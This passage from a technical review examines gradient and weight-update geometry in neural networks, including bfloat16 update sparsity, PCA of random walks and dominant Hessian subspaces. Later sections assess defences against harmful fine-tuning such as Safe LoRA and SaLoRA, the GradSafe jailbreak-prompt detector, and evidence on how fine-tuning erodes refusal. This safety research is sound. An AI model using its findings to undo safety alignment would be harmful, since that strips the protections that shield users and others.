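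The best layer also depended on how Vitel and Chhabra combined the scores. With Mistral and a plain inner product of gradients, the output layer ranked 12th when they averaged scores over validation examples, but first when they chose which training examples to remove by a vote across validation examples. The studies also had different aims, since Yeh and colleagues wanted to explain individual predictions and Vitel and Chhabra wanted to find bad labels. A layer that worked well in one study is a reasonable first guess for another, but it needs testing on the new model and task.

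### Choosing slices on separate data

In *GradSafe*, Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) used a finer restriction to detect prompts meant to get harmful answers from a model. They paired each prompt with the reply "Sure" and computed the gradient of the loss in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They cut every gradient matrix into its rows and columns, which gave about 2.5 million slices.

They chose slices using only two unsafe and two safe prompts. For each slice, they averaged the two unsafe gradients and measured the cosine between each prompt's gradient and this average. They kept a slice if the mean cosine of the unsafe prompts exceeded that of the safe prompts by more than 1, which left about 12% of rows and 4% of columns. They scored a new prompt by averaging its gradient's cosines with the unsafe averages over these slices.

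The gaps on the four selection prompts are inflated because the reference contains the unsafe prompts themselves. Even two unrelated vectors of equal length each have a cosine of 0.71 with their average. Reporting those gaps as the result would have been a serious problem, but Xie and colleagues tested the chosen slices on other prompts. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, the slices achieved an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.755, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.633 for the cosine over the whole gradient.

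The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from choosing the right slices. The restricted score averages many separate cosines, so every slice counts equally, while the whole-gradient cosine gives most weight to the parts with the longest gradients. Averaging over all 2.5 million slices, or over a random selection as large as the chosen one, would separate the effect of choosing slices from the effect of weighting them equally.

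Xie and colleagues do have good evidence that the signal depends on safety training. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, the method scored 0.936 with the chat model but only 0.574 with the pretrained model, which had no such training. A detector that always gave the same score would get about 0.44, the share of unsafe prompts in the set.

### Sparse updates and number precision

Sometimes training seems to select the coordinates. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not changed. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. If reinforcement learning really used a small subnetwork, it would be natural to compare updates within that subnetwork.

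They also trained models in which only the changed weights could move. In two experiments, 94% and 90.5% of the final weights matched those from ordinary training. However, the frozen weights were almost certain to match, since they did not move in one ordinary run and barely moved in the other. The agreement among the weights that did change must therefore have been lower than these figures.

Later work traced most of the apparent sparsity to rounding. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Neighbouring values near a weight w are about |w|/128 apart, so rounding erases changes smaller than about |w|/256. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 to change its stored value, but a typical Adam step at a learning rate of 0.000003 moves it by about 0.000003.

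Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of gradient entries were non-zero at each step, yet about 99% of the weights kept the same bfloat16 value. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) used the rounding threshold to predict that 0.3% to 0.7% of one model's weights would change after rounding at each step, and measured 0.4% to 0.5%. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that 2.4% of the weights in a 30-billion-parameter model changed in a format with finer rounding than bfloat16, but only 0.07% in an 8-bit format.

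The most direct test is to train with more precise numbers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) repeated its reinforcement learning in a 32-bit format. The models performed identically, and their updates were not sparse at all.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) improved how changed weights are counted. Mukherjee and colleagues had treated a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001, which misses real changes when the weight itself is smaller than about 0.001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues used a threshold based on the rounding of each weight and found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity.

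They argue that precision can't be the whole explanation, because common training software accumulates updates in 32 bits even when the model runs in 16. Many small steps could then add up to a visible change, but only if they tend to have the same sign. A thousand steps of 0.000001 with random signs move a weight by about 0.00003, which is too little to change the stored value of a weight of 0.02.

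They also argue that different runs change the same weights. For pairs of runs among five models trained from the same starting point, they divided the number of weights both runs changed by the number at least one changed. In one query matrix this overlap was 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues, who defined overlap differently, found a similar excess between two random seeds, with an overlap of about 60% compared with 37%.

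Rounding could produce at least part of this excess. Runs from the same base model start with the same small weights, and small weights need the least movement to change their stored values. The chance levels assume that every weight in a matrix is equally likely to change, so a better baseline would shuffle the changes only among weights of similar size. *The Path Not Taken* also reports that rotating the weight matrices in a way that preserves the model's function removes the overlap. This result doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because the rotation also changes which entries are small.

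The difference between two stored models can therefore be sparse even when the training movement was not. The earlier limit of 0.45 on the cosine between an update to 20% of the weights and an evenly spread vector applies to the stored difference, but may not apply to the movement in the 32-bit weights. Restricting a cosine to the weights whose stored values changed also favours small weights, whatever their role in the task, so it is better to compare the 32-bit copies where they exist.

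### When a restriction is sound

TopK-Cosine chooses entries by the size of r, without using the gradients. For unrelated isotropic gradients, this widens the spread of cosines but keeps their average at zero. Choosing entries by how well the two vectors agree is much worse. For two unrelated vectors of random normal numbers, keeping only the entries whose signs match gives an expected cosine of about 0.64, however many entries there are.

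Picking the best component after seeing the results is a milder form of the same mistake. With 1,000 entries per component, the highest of ten independent chance cosines averages about 0.05. Researchers can avoid the mistake by fixing the coordinates before they compute any cosines, or by choosing them on separate data, as Xie and colleagues did.

Any control needs the same selection procedure. If the control is a gradient from unrelated data, the analyst should compare it with r on the same 1,000 entries. If it is a different weight update, the analyst should use that update's own 1,000 largest entries, because it may have barely changed the entries that safety training changed most. The analyst should also report the full cosine and the shares p_g and p_r, so that readers can see how much of the agreement the restriction keeps.

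## Simulation and training experiments: does learning happen in a small subspace?

A researcher can restrict a comparison to a few directions that each combine many parameters, rather than to individual parameters. If learning took place in a subspace of ten dimensions, the millions of other dimensions would only pull the cosine toward zero, and projecting both vectors onto the subspace would remove this effect. Two findings make such a subspace look plausible, but neither shows that one exists. Plots of training paths often look almost two-dimensional, but a random walk produces the same kind of plot. Gradients can also lie mostly along a few steep directions, yet networks stop learning when researchers confine them to those directions.

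### Principal components of a random walk

To plot a training path, researchers save the weights at many steps and apply principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the saved weights vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. The first two components often account for most of the variance, so training can seem to happen in only a few dimensions.

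Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA gives for a random walk, in which the steps are independent and average zero. If the walk has many more dimensions than steps, component k accounts for a share of the variance equal to

6/(π²k²)

The formula puts 61% of the variance in the first component, 76% in the first two, 95% in the first 12 and 99% in the first 66. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely.

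This happens because independent steps in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. If each step has length 1, the inner product of the positions after s and t steps is approximately the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of s and t. PCA depends only on these inner products, so every long walk gives nearly the same result, whichever directions its steps took. Positions close together in time share almost all their steps, so most of the variance is in slow changes. The first component follows half a cosine wave over the whole walk, the second a full wave and the third one and a half. The kth component has 1/k² of the first component's variance.

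Plotting two of these waves against each other gives a Lissajous curve. For the first two components the curve is a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. This parabola looks like the path of a network that moves steadily in one direction and then turns, even though every step was random.

The variance shares describe the walk's positions, which look two-dimensional even though every step takes a new direction. Each component is a weighted sum of all n steps, and an average step has only 1/n of its squared length along each component. In a walk of 1,000 steps, the first two components account for 76% of the variance in position but only 0.2% of the squared length of an average step.

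Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared this baseline with two real training runs, one of a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and one of a version of ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 150,000 steps. They compressed the ResNet-50 weights to 30,000 numbers by random projection and analysed 1,500 consecutive steps from the beginning, middle and end of training. The variance shares generally matched those of a random walk, except that the first component was larger, especially at the end. They interpret this as a random walk with a strong drift in one direction.

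The linear classifier's training path looked more like a random walk in a bowl, where the pull towards the minimum grows with distance. At first the walk spreads out as if there were no pull. Later, the pull balances the noise and the walk wanders at a nearly constant distance from the minimum. The pull balances the noise sooner along steep directions than flat ones, so in a long run the flattest directions come to dominate the principal components.

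A first component that explains well over 61% of the variance is therefore evidence of drift, but a smooth curve or two components that together explain 76% are not evidence that learning is low-dimensional. The baseline also changes if the steps shrink during training, so a fair comparison needs a random walk with the same step sizes. Even real drift does not show that movement in the plotted plane reduced the loss, and testing that requires restricting the training itself.

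### The dominant subspace

In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) compared individual gradients, rather than whole paths, with the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The Hessian's eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along its eigenvectors. In a classifier with k classes, about k eigenvalues are usually much larger than the rest, and their eigenvectors span the dominant subspace. The dimension of this subspace depends on the task as well as the data. When Gur-Ari and colleagues relabelled handwritten digits as odd or even, they found two large eigenvalues instead of ten.

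They measured how much of the gradient's squared length lay in the dominant subspace of three image classifiers. The share started small but soon rose close to 1. In the smallest network, with about 90,000 parameters, ten random directions would contain about 0.01% of the squared length, so the alignment was far above chance. The subspace also changed little after about the first 100 steps, while the span of the next ten eigenvectors kept changing quickly.

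To first order, a small step against the gradient g reduces the loss by the learning rate times |g|². If nearly all of |g|² lies in the dominant subspace, a step that uses only that part of the gradient should reduce the loss by nearly as much. Gur-Ari and colleagues therefore suggested that learning may happen in a tiny subspace, although their paper's title states this without the "may". They also noted that using only the dominant part could change the later course of training, and left that experiment for future work.

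### Training with and without the dominant part

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, ran the experiment. They started with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses batch gradients. Once the dominant part had on average more than 95% of the gradient's length, or about 90% of its squared length, they continued training in two ways. One version used only the dominant part of each step, and the other used only the rest. The main experiments covered three small networks:

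| Network | Training data | Dominant directions |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 5,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 5,000 photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 1,000 sentences labelled by sentiment (SST2) | 2 |

In all three, the dominant part stopped reducing the loss and slowly increased it in the long run. The rest of the step trained the networks as well as ordinary SGD, although it was only a small part of each gradient. The networks still had plenty to learn at the switch, when the convolutional network classified about 53% of its training examples correctly and the transformer about 69%. In a preliminary test on the full MNIST dataset, training without the dominant part also led to test accuracy similar to that of ordinary SGD.

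Training with only the dominant part also failed for two standard image classifiers, with a different loss function and with other optimizers, including Adam. This is strong evidence against the original suggestion, at least for small classifiers. The implications for language models are less clear. Their classes are the tokens in a vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of them, so a dominant subspace with one direction per class would not be tiny.

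Song and colleagues also traced the alignment to noise in SGD. When they switched from SGD to gradient descent on the full dataset, the share of the gradient in the dominant subspace fell almost immediately to near zero, and switching back restored it. Yet the two methods followed nearly the same path through parameter space. The noise in the SGD steps had moved the weights slightly, to a point where the full-dataset gradient has a very different direction. Noise in the measured gradient can't explain the difference, because both measurements used the full dataset.

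### Why most of the gradient can hold little of the loss

A loss with two variables shows how this works:

L = ½(100x² + 0.01y²)

At x = 0.01 and y = 10, the gradient is (1, 0.1), so 99% of its squared length lies along x. But x contributes only 0.005 of the total loss of 0.505, so even a perfect step along x would reduce the loss by only 1%.

Along a direction with curvature λ, the gradient g is λ times the distance from the minimum, and the removable loss is λ/2 times the distance squared, which equals g²/(2λ). For a gradient of a given size, the removable loss is therefore smaller when the curvature is higher.

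Now suppose the learning rate is 0.01 and sampling noise adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 to each gradient entry. Along x, a step without noise would land exactly on the minimum, so the noise alone determines where x ends up, typically about 0.01 away. The next step removes this displacement and adds a new one of the same size. Along y, each step removes only 0.01% of the distance, but this progress accumulates. After 10,000 steps, the expected loss is:

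- 0.075 with ordinary steps
- 0.075 with steps along y only
- 0.505 with steps along x only, the same as at the start

The first-order argument is correct for a single step. Without noise, one step along x would reduce the loss by 0.005 and one along y by only 0.0001. The argument fails over many steps because the larger reduction is available only once, and noise keeps undoing it.

The example also shows why a gradient can be a poor guide to the weight update that training produces. The first step without noise points along (−1, −0.1), while the total movement over 10,000 steps is about 6.3 along y and almost nothing along x. The cosine between these two vectors is about 0.1, even though the space has two dimensions and both vectors come from the same task.

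Song and colleagues describe such a loss as a valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor. Noise pushes the weights a little way up the walls, where the gradient points mostly back towards the floor. Large steps can have the same effect without noise, because the weights overshoot the floor and bounce from wall to wall. When Song and colleagues trained on the full dataset with a large learning rate, the gradient again lay mostly in the dominant subspace, and the dominant part again did not reduce the loss.

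Momentum, which adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each step, largely cancels the bouncing. For the fully connected network, Song and colleagues calculated effective learning rates for the parts of the gradient inside and outside the dominant subspace. Adding momentum to full-dataset training with a learning rate of 0.01 raised the effective rate outside the subspace to 0.1005 and lowered the rate inside it to 0.0012. This amount of momentum would produce the same tenfold increase if the gradient never changed, so the movement outside the dominant subspace must have been very consistent from step to step.

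### What the steep directions do

The dominant part matters more at the start of training. If the example begins at x = 1 instead of 0.01, x accounts for 50 of the total loss of 50.5, so steps along x reduce the loss by far the fastest. Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, saw this early phase in a small network trained on digits. When they switched to the dominant part alone at about step 30, the loss kept falling until about step 50 and then levelled off. Training without the dominant part was slower than usual during the same period.

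The dominant part also keeps training stable. Zakarin and Singh trained a fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and removed the 20 steepest directions from every step. At a learning rate of 0.01, this lowered test accuracy from 39.7% with ordinary SGD to between 37.6% and 38.4%, depending on how many examples they used to estimate the Hessian. At a learning rate of 0.1, it lowered accuracy from 40.8% to between 19.9% and 32.5%. In a related experiment on digits, the curvature levelled off under ordinary SGD but kept rising throughout training without the dominant part. A likely reason is that the floor of a real valley bends, so the weights need regular corrections to stay near it.

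*BSFA* (2025) reports the same division between the two parts of each step. Rescaling the dominant part mainly affected stability, while rescaling the rest markedly affected training speed. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports the same pattern when several workers train copies of a network separately and average them from time to time. The part of the averaged update outside the dominant subspace sustained most of the training. The dominant part contributes little lasting progress after the early phase, but it is still useful because it affects stability.

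### Step size and "suspicious alignment"

Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, analysed the role of the step size for quadratic losses with any number of dimensions. Let c be the distance from the minimum along an eigenvector with curvature λ, and let κ² be the variance of the gradient noise along it. If each step uses only some of the eigenvectors, the expected loss falls when the learning rate is below

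2 Σλ²c² / (Σλ³c² + Σλκ²)

where the sums run over the eigenvectors in use. The numerator comes from the gradient's first-order effect. In the denominator, the first term is the cost of overshooting and the second is the cost of noise.

For the two-variable example, the limit is 0.01 for steps along x and 1.98 for steps along y. Ordinary training is stable up to a learning rate of 0.02. At learning rates between 0.01 and 0.02, a step along x alone would raise the expected loss from this starting point, while a step along y alone would lower it. The example's learning rate of 0.01 is exactly at the limit for x because noise has already pushed x to the distance at which each step adds as much loss as it removes.

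Deng and colleagues prove that a range of this kind exists whenever the dominant share of the gradient is below a critical value. This value approaches 1 as the gap between the dominant and remaining eigenvalues grows, as long as the loss is not yet close to its minimum. In their analysis, when training starts far from the valley floor, the dominant share falls at first because steps quickly remove the distance along steep directions. Once the weights are near the valley floor, noise produces the alignment by raising the share again until it settles at a stable level. In simulations with 500 dimensions, 50 of them dominant, this level approached 1 as the gap grew.

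The theory is harder to apply to real networks because it assumes that the dominant directions are a fixed fraction of all directions. They made up 10% of directions in the simulations but only about 0.01% in the smallest network of Gur-Ari and colleagues. Deng and colleagues show that, with small steps and equal noise in every direction, the share of the gradient's squared length that ends up in the dominant directions is approximately their share of the total curvature. If each dominant direction is 100 times as steep as each of the others, that share is 92% for 50 dominant directions out of 500 but only about 1% for ten out of 90,000. The high alignment in real networks therefore requires the remaining directions to be far flatter than that, or the noise to be concentrated along the steep ones.

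### Other small subspaces

Networks can learn in some small subspaces. Song and colleagues cite an experiment in which ResNet8 learned to classify CIFAR-10 images in 15 dimensions without losing test accuracy. Those dimensions came from PCA of earlier training paths, so they would mostly run along the valley floor, while the dominant directions run up its walls. In the two-variable example, the first principal component would lie close to the y-axis.

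This success shows that the subspace contains a good solution, but not that the earlier training stayed within 15 dimensions. Such a subspace is easier to find when a previous run has already found a good solution. A single straight line connects the start and end of any run, and PCA tends to find directions whose span nearly contains that line. Even for a pure random walk, the first 15 components contain 97% of the squared distance from start to finish.

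Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, tried to find the directions that training leaves unchanged. For a network with 4,810 parameters that classifies small images of digits, they calculated how a tiny change to each starting weight would alter every final weight. The results form a matrix called the training Jacobian. Its singular values show how much training magnifies or shrinks a change along each of a set of perpendicular directions.

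About 3,000 of the singular values were extremely close to 1, and training left changes along the corresponding directions almost unaltered. Belrose and Scherlis call the span of these directions the bulk. Training magnified changes along about 500 other directions and shrank them along about 750.

They then retrained the network from the same starting weights, letting the weights move only within a chosen subspace. When they restricted training to the bulk, the network did not learn unless they enlarged the subspace to about 4,000 dimensions, more than the bulk contains. About 300 dimensions were enough when they chose the directions in which training most strongly cancels changes, and about 1,000 when they chose the directions in which it most strongly magnifies changes.

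Song and colleagues use "bulk" more broadly, for everything outside the dominant subspace, so their finding that networks learn well in the bulk need not contradict this result. Suppose the two-variable example had a third variable, z, that did not affect the loss. Song and colleagues' bulk would contain y and z, and training could make progress along y, whereas Belrose and Scherlis's bulk would contain only z, where no progress is possible. In the digit network, which has ten classes, Song and colleagues' definition would cover 4,800 of the 4,810 dimensions, including nearly all of the roughly 1,800 that Belrose and Scherlis's definition leaves out.

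Changes along the bulk directions of Belrose and Scherlis had almost no effect on the network's predictions for ordinary test images, but they did change its predictions for random noise and for images with inverted colours. Pixels that are blank in every training image would produce this result. The weights attached to such a pixel receive no gradient, so they keep their starting values, but they affect the predictions once the colours are inverted. Blank pixels would also help explain why networks with different random seeds had much more similar bulks than chance would predict, since the same pixels are blank for every seed.

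Belrose and Scherlis also cite earlier work in which networks learned standard image tasks in random subspaces with a few hundred to a few thousand dimensions. Successful training in 300 or 1,000 selected dimensions is therefore only weak evidence that those dimensions are special. The failure to train in the bulk is much more informative, because a random subspace with 3,000 of the network's 4,810 dimensions would almost certainly have been large enough to train in.

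## Projection experiments: is there a safety subspace in the weights?

Some defences against harmful fine-tuning also rely on small subspaces. Many developers release both a base language model, which only continues text, and an aligned model, which they have trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Several defences assume that the difference between the two models' weights spans the directions responsible for safe behaviour. A developer could then project any later fine-tuning update onto those directions and discard the rest. Such projections often make fine-tuned models safer, but random projections also reduce harm, and the directions with the largest effect on safety seem to matter about as much for ordinary skills.

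### Safe LoRA and SaLoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed a projection that needs no data and no extra training. The developer fine-tunes the aligned model with LoRA as usual, then does the following for each adapted weight matrix:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the aligned model's to get a matrix V.
2. Compute C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the length of V treated as one long vector.
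3. Take the cosine between the LoRA update ΔW and CΔW.
4. If the cosine is below a chosen threshold, replace ΔW with CΔW.

They tested this on a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of its answers from 1 to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness, LoRA | Harmfulness, Safe LoRA | Usefulness, LoRA | Usefulness, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 4.66 | 1.06 | 4.54 | 6.34 |
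| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 2.63 | 1.30 | 50.7% | 49.8% |
| 50,000 harmless instructions | 2.25 | 1.09 | 5.06 | 5.62 |

Usefulness is a chat-quality score out of 10, except for the summaries, where it is word overlap with reference summaries. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 1.06 for harmfulness, 6.31 for chat quality and 34% for summary overlap.

With purely harmful data, Safe LoRA restored the original scores almost exactly. The simplest explanation is that it removed nearly all of the fine-tuning. C is not a true projection, since doubling V doubles C. For a square V, the average eigenvalue of C equals the root-mean-square size of V's entries. If alignment changed a typical weight by 0.001, C would multiply an average direction by 0.001, nearly deleting any update unrelated to V.

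Hsu and colleagues also tried the exact projection formula, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. The matrices they adapted in Llama 2 are square, so this formula gives the identity matrix if V has full rank and is undefined otherwise. An exact calculation would therefore have left the harmfulness score at 4.66, but they report 1.18. Numerical error in the inverse is a likely reason.

The summarization result is harder to dismiss, because the model kept nearly all of its new skill. The experiment replaced the updates of only about 11% of the adapted matrices, but did not compare this with deleting the updates of those same matrices. It therefore doesn't show whether the alignment difference contributed anything beyond selecting the matrices. *CSULoRA* (2026), a later defence, starts from the same difference but gradually weakens the part of the update outside the estimated subspace instead of discarding it.

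Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, used a method that does not need the base model. They ran about 300 harmful prompts, paired with refusals, through the aligned model and recorded each adapted layer's outputs. For each layer, they found the 32 directions that account for most of these outputs. Throughout training, a fixed matrix removes those directions from what the LoRA adapter adds. They also started the adapter from directions that matter for the new task, because the method otherwise learned worse than ordinary LoRA.

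Safe LoRA keeps updates inside a subspace that contains the changes alignment made, while SaLoRA keeps them out of a subspace that contains the outputs an aligned layer produces on harmful prompts. The two methods are compatible in principle because the subspaces differ.

After training on harmless instructions with rank-16 adapters, the Llama 2 chat model gave harmful answers to 23.7% of test prompts with LoRA, 15.7% with Safe LoRA and 3.5% with SaLoRA. In a separate test on commonsense reasoning, SaLoRA averaged 62.9% accuracy with a harmful rate of 0%, compared with 59.2% and 7.8% for LoRA. A smaller update can't easily explain these results, since SaLoRA removes only 32 of 4,096 output directions.

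It is less clear that the 32 directions are specific to safety. A layer's largest outputs on harmful prompts may also be its largest outputs on any text, and protecting those could preserve the model's behaviour in general. Repeating the procedure with harmless prompts would test this. Preserving existing safety also can't fully explain the result, because one Mistral model's harmful rate fell from 47.8% before fine-tuning to 31.7% after. Li and colleagues suggest that training weakened other features, which made the safety features relatively stronger.

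### Keeping and removing the leading directions

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the assumption more directly on five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's and split the difference into perpendicular output directions, ranked by how much of the change each accounts for. They treated the span of the top k directions as a candidate safety subspace. Then they fine-tuned each aligned model on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers, and kept only the part of the update inside that subspace.

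In the projection experiments, one control used k directions chosen at random from the same alignment difference, and the other used the top k directions of a random matrix.

For all three kinds of subspace, the retained share of the update's energy (its squared length) grew linearly with k, the number of directions kept. A quarter of the directions held about a quarter of the energy, whether the training data were useful or harmful. Neither kind of update was noticeably concentrated in the leading alignment directions.

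The effects on behaviour were less uniform. Harmful fine-tuning raised Llama 2's harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41. Keeping a quarter of the directions gave a score of 2.34 for the leading directions and 1.91 for either control. The next table shows such scores as the share of fine-tuning's full effect that remained with a quarter of the directions kept. Usefulness is measured by accuracy on school mathematics problems.

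| Model | Harm: leading | Harm: random choice | Harm: random matrix | Usefulness: leading | Usefulness: random choice | Usefulness: random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 20% | 19% | 43% | 21% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35% | 12% | 4% | 27% | 18% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32% | 17% | 12% | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39% | 24% | 20% | 35% | 13% | 17% |
| Llama 2 7B | 36% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
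| Average | 37% | 17% | 13% | 29% | 19% | 20% |

Projecting a harmful update onto the leading alignment directions preserved more of the harm than projecting it onto random ones, contrary to Safe LoRA's rationale. In the controls, discarding three quarters of the directions removed most of the harm whichever directions remained, so a fall in harmfulness after a projection is not evidence that the subspace is special.

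Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike. The averages fit this only roughly, since the leading directions' advantage over randomly chosen ones is 21 percentage points for harm and 10 for usefulness. But the usefulness figures are very noisy. In Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics training raised accuracy by only seven points, so one point of accuracy is 14% of the effect.

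They also ran the opposite test, fine-tuning on a mixture of 20% harmful answers and 80% mathematics and then removing the leading directions from the update. If those directions were specific to harm, harmfulness should have fallen faster than accuracy. Instead, both fell as they removed more directions. Removing the leading directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did, and lowered harmfulness by about the same amount. These results come from the paper's graphs. The accompanying tables show scores that rise with the number of directions, so they seem to describe the opposite projection. The removal experiment weakly suggests that the leading directions matter more for usefulness, while the experiment that kept only those directions weakly suggests that they matter more for harm, so neither is strong evidence.

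Several further checks support the main result. Scores on a broad knowledge test stayed within about a percentage point under all the projections, and the models refused only 3% to 6% of harmless prompts, so neither general damage to the models nor excessive caution can explain the changes in harmfulness. Projecting single layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B also did not separate safety from usefulness. A Llama model safety-trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, showed the same pattern.

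### Why beating chance is not enough

Ponkshe and colleagues then asked whether some other subspace might carry safety. Alignment increases safety and harmful fine-tuning reduces it, so a safety subspace should appear as an overlap between their updates. For each update, they took the smallest set of leading directions that held a chosen share of its energy, then measured the subspace overlap between these sets.

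The overlap between the alignment update and the harmful update was above the chance level for random subspaces, but so was the overlap between every other pair of updates. Exceeding chance therefore does not by itself indicate a safety subspace. The useful and harmful updates overlapped more than the alignment and harmful updates, which were not the most overlapping pair in any layer of any model.

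Updates to the same weight matrix can overlap for many reasons unrelated to safety. Each example's gradient for a weight matrix is built from the layer's input and the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. If those output gradients mostly lie in a few common directions, every update will too, whatever the training data. The random baseline assumes that no such directions exist. Suppose the overlap expected by chance is 0.02, and the harmful update has an overlap of 0.15 with the alignment update and 0.25 with a useful update trained on mathematics. The overlap with the alignment update is far above chance, but it is smaller than the overlap with the mathematics update.

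The useful update is a much better comparison than a random subspace, but it isn't perfectly matched. The useful and harmful updates both came from supervised fine-tuning of the same aligned model, while the alignment update came from the developer's much longer training of the base model. The training method alone can make a large difference. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026), the smallest angle between the ten leading directions of two updates was typically 6.7 degrees for supervised fine-tuning and a reward-weighted variant of it, but 54.6 degrees for supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The high overlap between the useful and harmful updates could therefore partly reflect their shared training method.

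A second comparison reduces this problem. Ponkshe and colleagues made their own safety-tuned models by fine-tuning the base models on safe answers, so the safety, useful and harmful updates all came from supervised fine-tuning. The safety update overlapped much more with the useful update than with the harmful one, and the training method can't explain that difference.

The amount of data could still explain the difference in overlap. At 32 examples per step, training took 625 steps on the 20,000 useful examples and 125 on the 4,000 harmful ones. The longer run's leading directions may be more reliable and so overlap more with any related update. Training on equal numbers of examples would settle this. The safety-tuned models also weren't very safe. Llama 2 scored 3.54 out of 5 for harmfulness after safety tuning, compared with 1.74 for the developer's aligned version, so the safety update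 may contain little of what makes an aligned model refuse.

The study does not rule out other kinds of safety subspace. The projections covered only the output side of each matrix, but refusal might depend on which inputs a layer responds to. Even the smallest setting kept 1% of the directions, or about 40 in a matrix with 4,096 rows, so the experiment could have missed a mechanism that uses only one or two. Safety could also have a nonlinear structure that no projection isolates. Ponkshe and colleagues note that their results are compatible with activation steering, which changes refusals by adding a direction to a model's internal state. Such a direction can work in one model without belonging to a stable subspace that affects only safety.

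### Evidence that safety is low-dimensional

Other researchers look for safety in the curvature of the loss. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the Fisher information matrix, which they estimated by taking the outer product of each example's log-probability gradient with itself and averaging over examples. The matrix's eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are directions in which a small weight change strongly affects the model's answers.

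The experiment compared 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals against 100 science questions paired with correct answers. The largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals and 27% for science answers. In the second-to-last layer, the figures were 72% and 22%. The science questions are a much stronger baseline than random directions.

Repeated wording could also explain this concentration. Refusals tend to use the same few phrases, so their gradients probably share a large common component, which would be enough to produce one large eigenvalue. If this component held half of the gradients' average squared length, the top eigenvalue's share would be about 50%. A stock reply to harmless questions, such as "I'm happy to help with that", would be a useful control because it might produce the same concentration.

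Guo and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the largest safety eigenvalue in part of the last layer 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for science answers. They attribute the loss of refusals to this sharpening. But the gradient of a log-probability tends to be larger when the model assigns the answer a lower probability. A model that has stopped refusing would therefore have larger gradients on refusals, so the loss of refusals could have caused the sharpening.

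These results are compatible with those of Ponkshe and colleagues, because the safety gradients could be concentrated in a few directions where the mathematics or science gradients are also large. Guo and colleagues measured how concentrated each set of gradients was, but a separate safety subspace would also require the leading safety and science directions to differ. Measuring the overlap between the two sets of leading eigenvectors would test that.

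Guo et al. dispute the idea that conflicting gradients are the main cause of safety loss. In their experiments, random examples and those with the highest or lowest gradient scores all damaged safety to a similar degree. He et al. had found a large difference between examples selected in these ways, so how much the choice of examples matters seems to depend on the model and setup.

Misaligned models also appear to share directions. Nadaf cites work by Arturi and colleagues, who found that different narrow tasks update overlapping low-rank parameter subspaces. Like the overlaps above, these need to be compared with overlaps from harmless fine-tuning. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that ten principal components of the activations held 60% to 70% of the information in misaligned responses. That percentage would be more informative alongside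 the same figure for ordinary responses, which may be just as concentrated.

### Updates that start orthogonal and then turn

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that a near-right angle at the start of fine-tuning gives false reassurance. They define the safety-sensitive subspace as the span of the leading eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix for safe answers. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H its Hessian. After a short training time t, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, the weights have moved by approximately

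−t g + (t²/2) H g

If g is orthogonal to the sensitive subspace, the first term doesn't move the weights into it. But H g can still have a component inside the subspace, and then the movement into it grows with t². The safety loss grows with the square of that movement, so it grows with t⁴.

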